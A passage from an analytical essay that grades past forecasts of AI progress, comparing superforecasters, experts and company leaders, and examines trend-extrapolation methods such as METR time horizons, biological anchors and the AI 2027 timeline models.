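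His grades need some adjustment. When he wrote, the earliest median date in the 2022 survey, 2024, had not yet passed. No milestone could have counted as late, so "nine early, none late" is not very informative. The eight results outside the 90% ranges are stronger evidence against the forecasters, since good forecasters would have had about three at most. The 2016 researchers' good score should also be lower now, because they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and it has done so about forty years early.

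The Forecasting Research Institute had a better design. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
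|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters by much more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines for taking carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Specialists seem to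 have expected more change in their own subjects than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than they would have by mechanically predicting either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Their short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so we can't yet use the tournament to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

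The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey for 2025 in which every question had the same deadline, the end of the year. It attracted 421 forecasters, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad. Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the answers, reports these results:

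| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
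| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), apart from Cybench. They did much worse on revenue and public concern. The revenue figure they started from was several months old, but that explains only part of the error. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and a forecaster who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating to "high" for models helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it did.

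Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate about the next year as those who expected them later. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy was little help in judging long-run forecasts.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, should eventually provide the best record. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its members every month since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, whose median forecast is that by 2030 AI will assist in 18% of American working hours and use 7% of the country's electricity. Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but AI has already come close to the year-end forecasts on one short-range question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 members estimated the length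 of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median.

A grader can sometimes find fault with forecasts before the outcomes are known. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. Carlini (2025) found that on a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever the answer. The other questions showed the same overconfidence. Respondents could always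 have answered "between 0% and 100%", but hardly any did. Carlini saw overconfidence both in people who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and in people who thought language models were a fad.

Carlini's readers volunteered, so they may not be typical. But his finding fits with the good medians in the AI Digest survey, because overconfident people's errors partly cancel out when they are in opposite directions. In the institute's tournament, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. One person's confident date for AGI deserves much less trust than the median of a large group, though the median may still underestimate how fast AI will progress.

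### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics said he had fallen for the companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

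Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. As a member of LEAP, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which predicted faster progress than almost anyone else expected, put the leading company's yearly revenue rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

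His ranking of superforecasters below experts matches the result of the institute's tournament, which is reassuring because the institute chose its questions in advance. The ranking may already be out of date, though. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters, who are supposed to be good at changing their minds, have apparently done so on this subject.

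The verdict on company leaders is more generous than it sounds, because a prediction that takes 18 months to come true instead of six was wrong by a factor of three. If longer forecasts slipped by up to the same factor, Hassabis's decade for ending disease would become ten to thirty years, though they might not slip that way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", which are unlikely to be the most careful ones.

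### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous math problems, and people solved one in the next 25 years. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out.

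Other people had been even further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. He had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who got it right. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

On its own, the 5% forecast is weak evidence of bad judgment, because events given 5% should sometimes happen. The September result favours a person who said 50% over one who said 5% by ten to one, so the bolder person deserves more attention next time. But bold people had been wrong about the same thing a year earlier. *2025 in AI predictions* records one who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and none did. The November proof adds little to the case against the forecasters,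 because whatever made AI good enough for one problem probably helped with the other.

The miss is more serious because it resembles so many others. The same kind of forecaster had predicted slower progress than occurred on the Mathematical Olympiad, three benchmarks and software tasks. If these errors were just bad luck, some of the forecasts would have been too fast. It is reasonable to conclude that good forecasters have been underestimating AI's progress in mathematics and programming. That conclusion doesn't extend to forecasts about AI curing diseases or killing people, because mathematicians can check a proof without running a clinical trial, and nobody has to build, license or buy anything for the proof to be true.

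The miss also depends on who decides what "solved" means. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland about a similar LEAP question, on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. Under the rules for that question, the Clay Institute must recognise the solution, and it waits at least two years after publication. Mayland realised that a solution would have to be published by the end of 2025 to meet the 2027 deadline, so he put the chance for 2027 at 2%. He will almost certainly get an excellent Brier score, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026, because he based his forecast on the Clay Institute's rules.

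Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median of about 20%. The biggest influence on his forecast was Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was sharing information or promoting his company. One of the problems was solved close to the date Hassabis suggested, but by a different company.

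In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which depends on an idea nobody has had yet. People can predict grind fairly well. For insight, they suggested much wider margins of error, and asked how anyone could estimate when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. On their view, 5% was a rough estimate that a forecaster should have been willing to revise a lot. Perhaps AI has turned some kinds of insight into grind, in which case forecasts of mathematical progress should get better, but a single year is too little evidence to tell.

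### Radiologists, programmers and propaganda

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and the AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted his mistake. Bolt, who writes for a conservative news site, concludes that AI makes workers more productive without eliminating their jobs, but evidence from one profession can't establish that for all the others.

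Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than doctors and that hospitals would then need no more radiologists. The first is a capability forecast and the second is an impact forecast, which doesn't follow from the first. Radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility when something goes wrong, and cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them.

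Dario Amodei made a similar prediction about programmers in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The ledger lists this as a miss too. By that autumn he was plainly wrong about the world as a whole, but the claim is hard to grade exactly because he might have meant code at Anthropic or code everywhere, and all the lines AI wrote or only the lines people kept. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so his prediction was more accurate for companies like his own than for other employers of programmers, such as banks and car makers.

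Longer scenarios have also been more accurate about technology than about politics and society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares the story with what happened. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and eventually work in teams as agents. He also got the approximate size of 2024's largest training run right. But he expected a large surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that changed people's political opinions, and an internet divided into ideological territories, perhaps including one for Christians. None of this happened on the scale he imagined. *AI 2027* has been accurate about technology so far, but it predicted that China would have merged its AI laboratories'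 efforts by mid-2026, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete.

Nardo's explanation is that technical forecasters can extend a line on a graph, which politics and culture don't offer. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to most of his story, so whoever grades it has to decide which details matter and how close they must be to count as correct. He did some of the grading himself and, to his credit, admitted his errors about propaganda and persuasion.

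Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too slow, so forecasters can improve by expecting faster progress. Superforecasters, for example, gave the AI results in the tournament an average probability of only 9.7%. Some forecasts of AI's impact have been right. Todd points out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. But other impact forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so raising or lowering all of them would not correct the errors. The AI Digest's forecasters guessed about half the true revenue and three times the true level of public concern. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was much too early, while LEAP members slightly underestimated how much work people would do with AI's help (about 4% of tasks by the end of 2025, against an actual 5.7%).

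Benchmarks may also make the capability forecasts look better than they are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that AI handles reliably in real work at OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends imply. The benchmark figure was 33 times the real-work figure for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. A forecaster can therefore predict a benchmark score correctly and still be badly wrong about how useful the system will be.

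### Why so many were wrong in the same direction

Good forecasters start from a base rate, but in AI the base rate has often been misleading. Mayland estimated that the seven Millennium problems had been open for an average of about 100 years, and people had solved one of them. That is one solution per 700 problem-years, so the chance of solving one of the remaining six in any given year is about 6/700, or less than 1%. Forecasters who said 5% were already well above the historical rate, but their estimate was still too low because that rate came from human mathematicians working without AI.

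Todd describes making a related mistake. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is normally good practice, but the faster trend continued. He also treated test scores as though they rose by equal amounts, when in the early stages they tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

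Cautious forecasts do work well on most subjects. In the institute's tournament, predicting that nothing would change did well, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that in about a million resolved questions on four platforms, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently biased. AI seems to be harder to forecast. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions about AI progress from a Metaculus tournament that it had paid for. Metaculus's combined forecast was only slightly better than chance on these questions, and worse than on the site's other numerical questions. Most of the 69 questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so the difficulty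 is not new.

Selection also distorts the record. Simon's chess prediction is famous because it failed, and few people quote the 1972 survey, in which most of the field was cautious. Successes can be selected too. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews argues that people who worried early about AI have a good short-run record, and names Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford. Both were well known before the AI Digest survey, in which they came third and fourteenth out of 421, so he isn't just picking lucky winners afterwards. But a community that makes thousands of public predictions will always have some impressive hits, so judging its record means counting the misses too, including the 60% forecast for a Millennium problem in 2025.

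Selection can also skew the record without any human bias. A question about whether AI will do something by the end of 2030 can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Anyone who grades such questions in 2026 therefore sees only the ones where the event came early. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and an ideal forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. When he graded the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, even this forecaster seemed to have given probabilities that were too low. He then examined 2,018 real questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had resolved early, but including them made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts.

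Some of the evidence that people underestimate AI has this flaw. Todd counts forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI had already beaten by October, when any forecasts that AI will fall short of were still open. (He mentions one that may fall short, his own guess of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue.) Lehmann proposes grading only questions whose deadlines have passed. The AI Digest survey meets that standard, and its benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate, with one of the five too high. However, its forecasters were unusually bullish, so their accuracy doesn't show that other people avoid underestimating AI. The bias also can't explain the tournament's 2.3% forecast for an Olympiad gold medal by mid-2025, since that deadline has passed.

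The last difficulty is that many of the questions are really the same question. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one general factor of capability. Take the four AI results in the tournament. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening, by the superforecasters' figures, would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

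or about one in 32,000, and nobody could put that down to bad luck. But if a single surprise, such as language models learning to reason sooner than expected, caused all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four figures. The comparison with the specialists changes in the same way. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, whereas any one of the questions gives between 2 and 4 to 1.

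The truth is somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows where. This makes a long list of hits weaker evidence than it looks, and a long list of misses too. A person who correctly predicted twenty benchmark scores for 2025 may have been right about only one thing, that progress would stay fast, and could have been wrong about all twenty if it had slowed. Questions about other years, and about hospitals, wages and elections as well as test scores, would provide stronger evidence. The tournament still has 134 open questions, and the next large group is due to be resolved in 2030.

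## Extending trends: time horizons, compute models and AI 2027

Most dates for advanced AI come from extending a trend. The method is respectable, since individual forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament could not beat a mechanical rule that assumed either no change or a continuation of the trend. The forecaster chooses something to measure, fits a curve to past measurements, continues the curve, and decides which point on it corresponds to the event people care about. A spreadsheet can fit the curve, but the forecaster has to judge whether the measure was a good one and whether a score of 167 means that researchers will lose their jobs.

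### From an hour to a working month

The most widely used trend belongs to METR. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software tasks, from picking a shell script out of a list of files (three seconds) to speeding up a trading simulator (eight hours), and gave the same tasks to AI systems. It then fitted a curve to each system's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

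Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's time horizon, the value of t at which it has a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An increase from 1 hour to 27 over 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. METR used new, harder tasks for the later figure, which may explain some of the difference between 4.2 and 3.6.

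A working month is about 167 hours. If the trend continues, the wait is

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon),

and log₂(167/27) is about 2.6 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours needs 6.2.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's recent trend) | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.2 months (simple average since March 2025) | October 2027 | January 2029 |
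| 7 months (METR's original trend) | June 2028 | July 2030 |

The fastest and slowest trends give dates that differ by nine months for the first target and by 21 months for the second. An error in the present horizon shifts the dates less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that METR's horizons could all be off by a factor of 2.3, because people vary so much in how fast they work. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months on the fast trend, however distant the target. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

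Somebody extrapolating the time horizon in March 2025 would have had to choose between two trends. Doubling every seven months, the average since 2019, implied a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026. Doubling every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, implied 32 hours. The actual horizon was 27 hours. The four-month trend was closer but was based on fewer models, so a cautious statistician would probably have chosen the seven-month trend and underestimated the horizon by a factor of almost four.

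### A ruler that keeps changing

METR's January 2026 revision shows how much measured time horizons depend on the choice of tasks. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. For the same models, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The starting date affects the doubling time even more. METR gives 196 days for the whole series and 89 days since 2024, so a forecaster can cite METR for either a slow trend or a fast one.

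Equal multiples of the time horizon also represent different gains in ability, depending on where they start. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between 2023 and 2025, so some of their apparent speed of progress in those years may have come from how the horizon is measured.

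In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, withdrew the forecast as much too conservative. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours. Either her first forecast was good and she abandoned it too soon, or the harder tasks made 27 hours indicate more capability in November than it would have in February. We can't tell which from the published numbers. The point estimates imply a doubling time of nearly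 eight months between February and November, but if the February model's horizon was really at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was under four months.

Kinniment and colleagues also say in their post's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Once models solve nearly every task in a set, their scores no longer show which model is stronger, and longer tasks are expensive to build. Timing three programmers on a single month-long task, at $100 an hour, would cost about $50,000. In January METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a forecaster extending a trend by five years will usually have to splice several benchmarks together.

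### Half the time is not reliably

A 50% success rate is a convenient statistical midpoint, but few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. In METR's original data, horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon reaches 80% on tasks of about five and a half hours. The same curve gives 95% on tasks of just under an hour and 99% on tasks of about eight minutes. The 99% figure is not reliable, since a few badly designed tasks would spoil any measurement at that level, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Requiring 80% success also delays a horizon of one working month by 2.3 doublings, to May 2028 on the fast trend and October 2029 on the slow one.

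Time horizons seem to be even shorter in real work. For the strongest models on 1 September 2026, Naam estimated that benchmark trends imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes, which he based on OpenAI's own records of how its researchers use AI. The gap between benchmark and workplace also widened between June and October. In an addendum, Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks researchers gave to AI may have been impossible, which would lower anyone's score. Even so, a factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or more than two years on METR's fast trend. Anyone who uses the trend to predict when workplaces will change needs an estimate of this gap and a reason to expect it to close.

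### What has to keep growing

These curves rise because people keep adding chips, money, researchers and ideas. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Developers had been using little of their computing power for this, so they could increase the amount very fast. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of their computing power, the amount can grow only about as fast as the total. The reasoning is good, but the slowdown had not arrived by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

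Budgets have limits too. If a company spends $1 billion on its largest training run in 2026 and triples that every year, its largest run in 2031 will cost $243 billion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. They expect AI progress to slow as a result, unless AI does enough of the research to compensate.

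Compute is fairly easy to project. Sarma and colleagues count it among the inputs with "genuine predictive signal", because it follows from the economics of hardware. But it may not be the input that matters most. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped to discover the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, so he has no obvious reason to understate the importance of compute. He adds that his company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders have usually guessed too high. Forecasters who extrapolate compute have therefore often used wrong figures for the less important cause. Nobody has a comparable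 theory of when researchers will find better algorithms, which is an instance of the difficulty Popper saw in predicting the growth of knowledge.

### A long task is not a research career

The forecast's last step, from horizon to event, goes beyond the data. If a model reached a horizon of 167 hours in September 2027, it would complete about half of a set of month-long software tasks with checkable answers. That would not show that it could replace a researcher, because researchers also decide which problems are worth a month. METR tested some of this in November, when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

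Transformer's *Against the METR graph* questions a still larger extrapolation, from software tasks to knowledge work in general, which people make when they use the graph to warn accountants about AI. Programming suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check the result in seconds, whereas a lawyer's advice may take years to prove wrong. Similar trends might exist in other professions, but forecasters would have to measure them there.

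### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a model that avoids benchmarks altogether. It asks when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The model has four inputs:

1. the amount of computation needed to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020
2. how fast better algorithms reduce that amount
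3. how fast computation gets cheaper
4. how much the richest project will spend

The first input draws on biology. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person reaches adulthood in less than a billion seconds, so a childhood takes up to about 10²⁴ operations. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution may have performed about 10⁴¹. Cotra put several estimates based on neural networks between these anchors and weighted all the anchors to produce a probability distribution for the computation required. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution below the amount of computation the richest project could buy by then. Her median was about 2050.

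The calculated date is very sensitive to the assumed rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest affordable run in 2025 is 10²⁶ operations and the requirement with that year's algorithms is 10³³. The shortfall is 23 doublings. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the price of computation halves at the same rate, and spending doubles every two years, the gap closes by 1.3 doublings a year and disappears in 2043. Cotra assumed a similar rate for algorithms. Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, the requirement had been halving about every eight months. Using that rate and changing nothing else moves the date to about 2035.

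Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's consumption is almost no guide to what an AI needs. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used similar reasoning in 1988 to arrive at 2010. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted, which is a matter of opinion. The model's advantage is that its inputs are visible. When its estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be much too slow, anybody could change that number and see how the forecast changed. In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040, and she has since revised her views on capabilities in the same direction.

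### The curves behind AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, put the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027. One of the models behind it started from METR's data. Its inputs were the horizon of the best current system at 80% success (about 15 minutes), the horizon a superhuman coder would need, the doubling time, and whether the doublings would speed up. A program drew a value for each input from ranges the forecasters had chosen, calculated a date, and repeated this thousands of times. It also allowed for AI speeding up research before that date.

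In a large share of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, n doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which never exceeds 45, so by the end of 2028 the horizon is infinite. From 15 minutes to a working year is 13 doublings, or about 34 months. Now suppose that the AI of 2025 had been a thousand times worse, and could manage only tasks that take a person one second. That adds ten doublings, but they delay the working year by only seven months. With a constant doubling time they would delay it by 45.

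A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique in June 2025 that focused mainly on this curve. A model that gives nearly the same date whatever AI can do today makes little use of the evidence about current AI. titotal also extended the curve backwards and found that it fitted METR's older data badly, and pointed out that a graph the team had shared did not show the curves the model used. Eli Lifland, who led the modelling, accepted the complaint about the graph, and the team revised the model. He kept the accelerating curve, arguing that if AI will some day complete tasks of any length as well as people can, its horizon must become infinite on some date, which cannot happen with steady doubling. That is a fair argument that the curve eventually bends upwards, but it does not show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

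By August 2026 the team itself had also conceded that using time horizons to predict when automation will arrive "has huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The team preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2 and that the doubling time was five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

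This replaces uncertainty about the target with uncertainty about the starting point. A METR experiment had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff gave an average answer of 4 in a survey. The same formula gives September 2027 when it starts from 4 and spring 2030 when it starts from 1.04. The team reports that its three ways of anchoring the full model agree closely and finds this somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the ranges for all three.

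The dates have moved a good deal in 2026:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast moved earlier partly because of new data. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), new models had continued the fast trend and METR's new tasks had steepened it. Kokotajlo also changed his judgment. He was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about half a year earlier. When the team compared AI 2027 with events, they found measurable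 progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75% and then to a range of 70–90%. The forecast could move earlier even though progress was slower than in the scenario because the team had previously pushed its dates well past 2027.

The November change is the largest, since a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to all its human researchers, is a harder milestone than an automated coder. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures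 that contained it, they got a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Keeping the runs that fit is the correct procedure if the model is sound. But an observation to which the model gave a probability of less than 4% is also evidence against the model. If a rival model had given it 20%, the odds should shift by at least five to one towards the rival, which might predict something quite different for 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but admit that they reached no strong conclusion. The observation itself is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3. If AI's share is 80% on a logarithmic scale (so that a factor of 2 becomes 2^0.8, or about 1.7), that range becomes 1.2 to 2.4. One of the team's own calculations assumed the lower end for May. Outsiders can't narrow the range,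 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

However, unlike most prophecies, the forecast states its assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, and it gives dates that can be checked. By January 2028, everyone will be able to see whether AI companies still want human researchers.

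### The Limits to Growth

In *The Doom Franchise*, Benjamin Recht (2026) compares AI 2027 with *The Limits to Growth*, which he considers an embarrassing precedent for such forecasts. In that 1972 book, Donella Meadows and her colleagues used a computer model called World3 to simulate the world until 2100. Recht thinks computers give people who expect the end of the world "illusory objectivity" in the form of charts and numbers.

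World3 linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. More industry produced more food and more people, but also used up resources and caused pollution, which eventually cut food production and raised the death rate. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in behaviour, output and population grew until some time in the 21st century and then collapsed. Other runs assumed more resources, better technology or deliberate limits on growth, and some ended in a stable world. Recht groups the book with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and was wrong about the scale of the famine. But Meadows and her colleagues made conditional predictions, and the collapse in their standard run was still decades away.

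Later data matched the model better than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that three decades of data had followed the standard run fairly closely and fitted the more hopeful scenarios less well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of World3. The best fits were a scenario with twice the resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, in which growth stops without a collapse.

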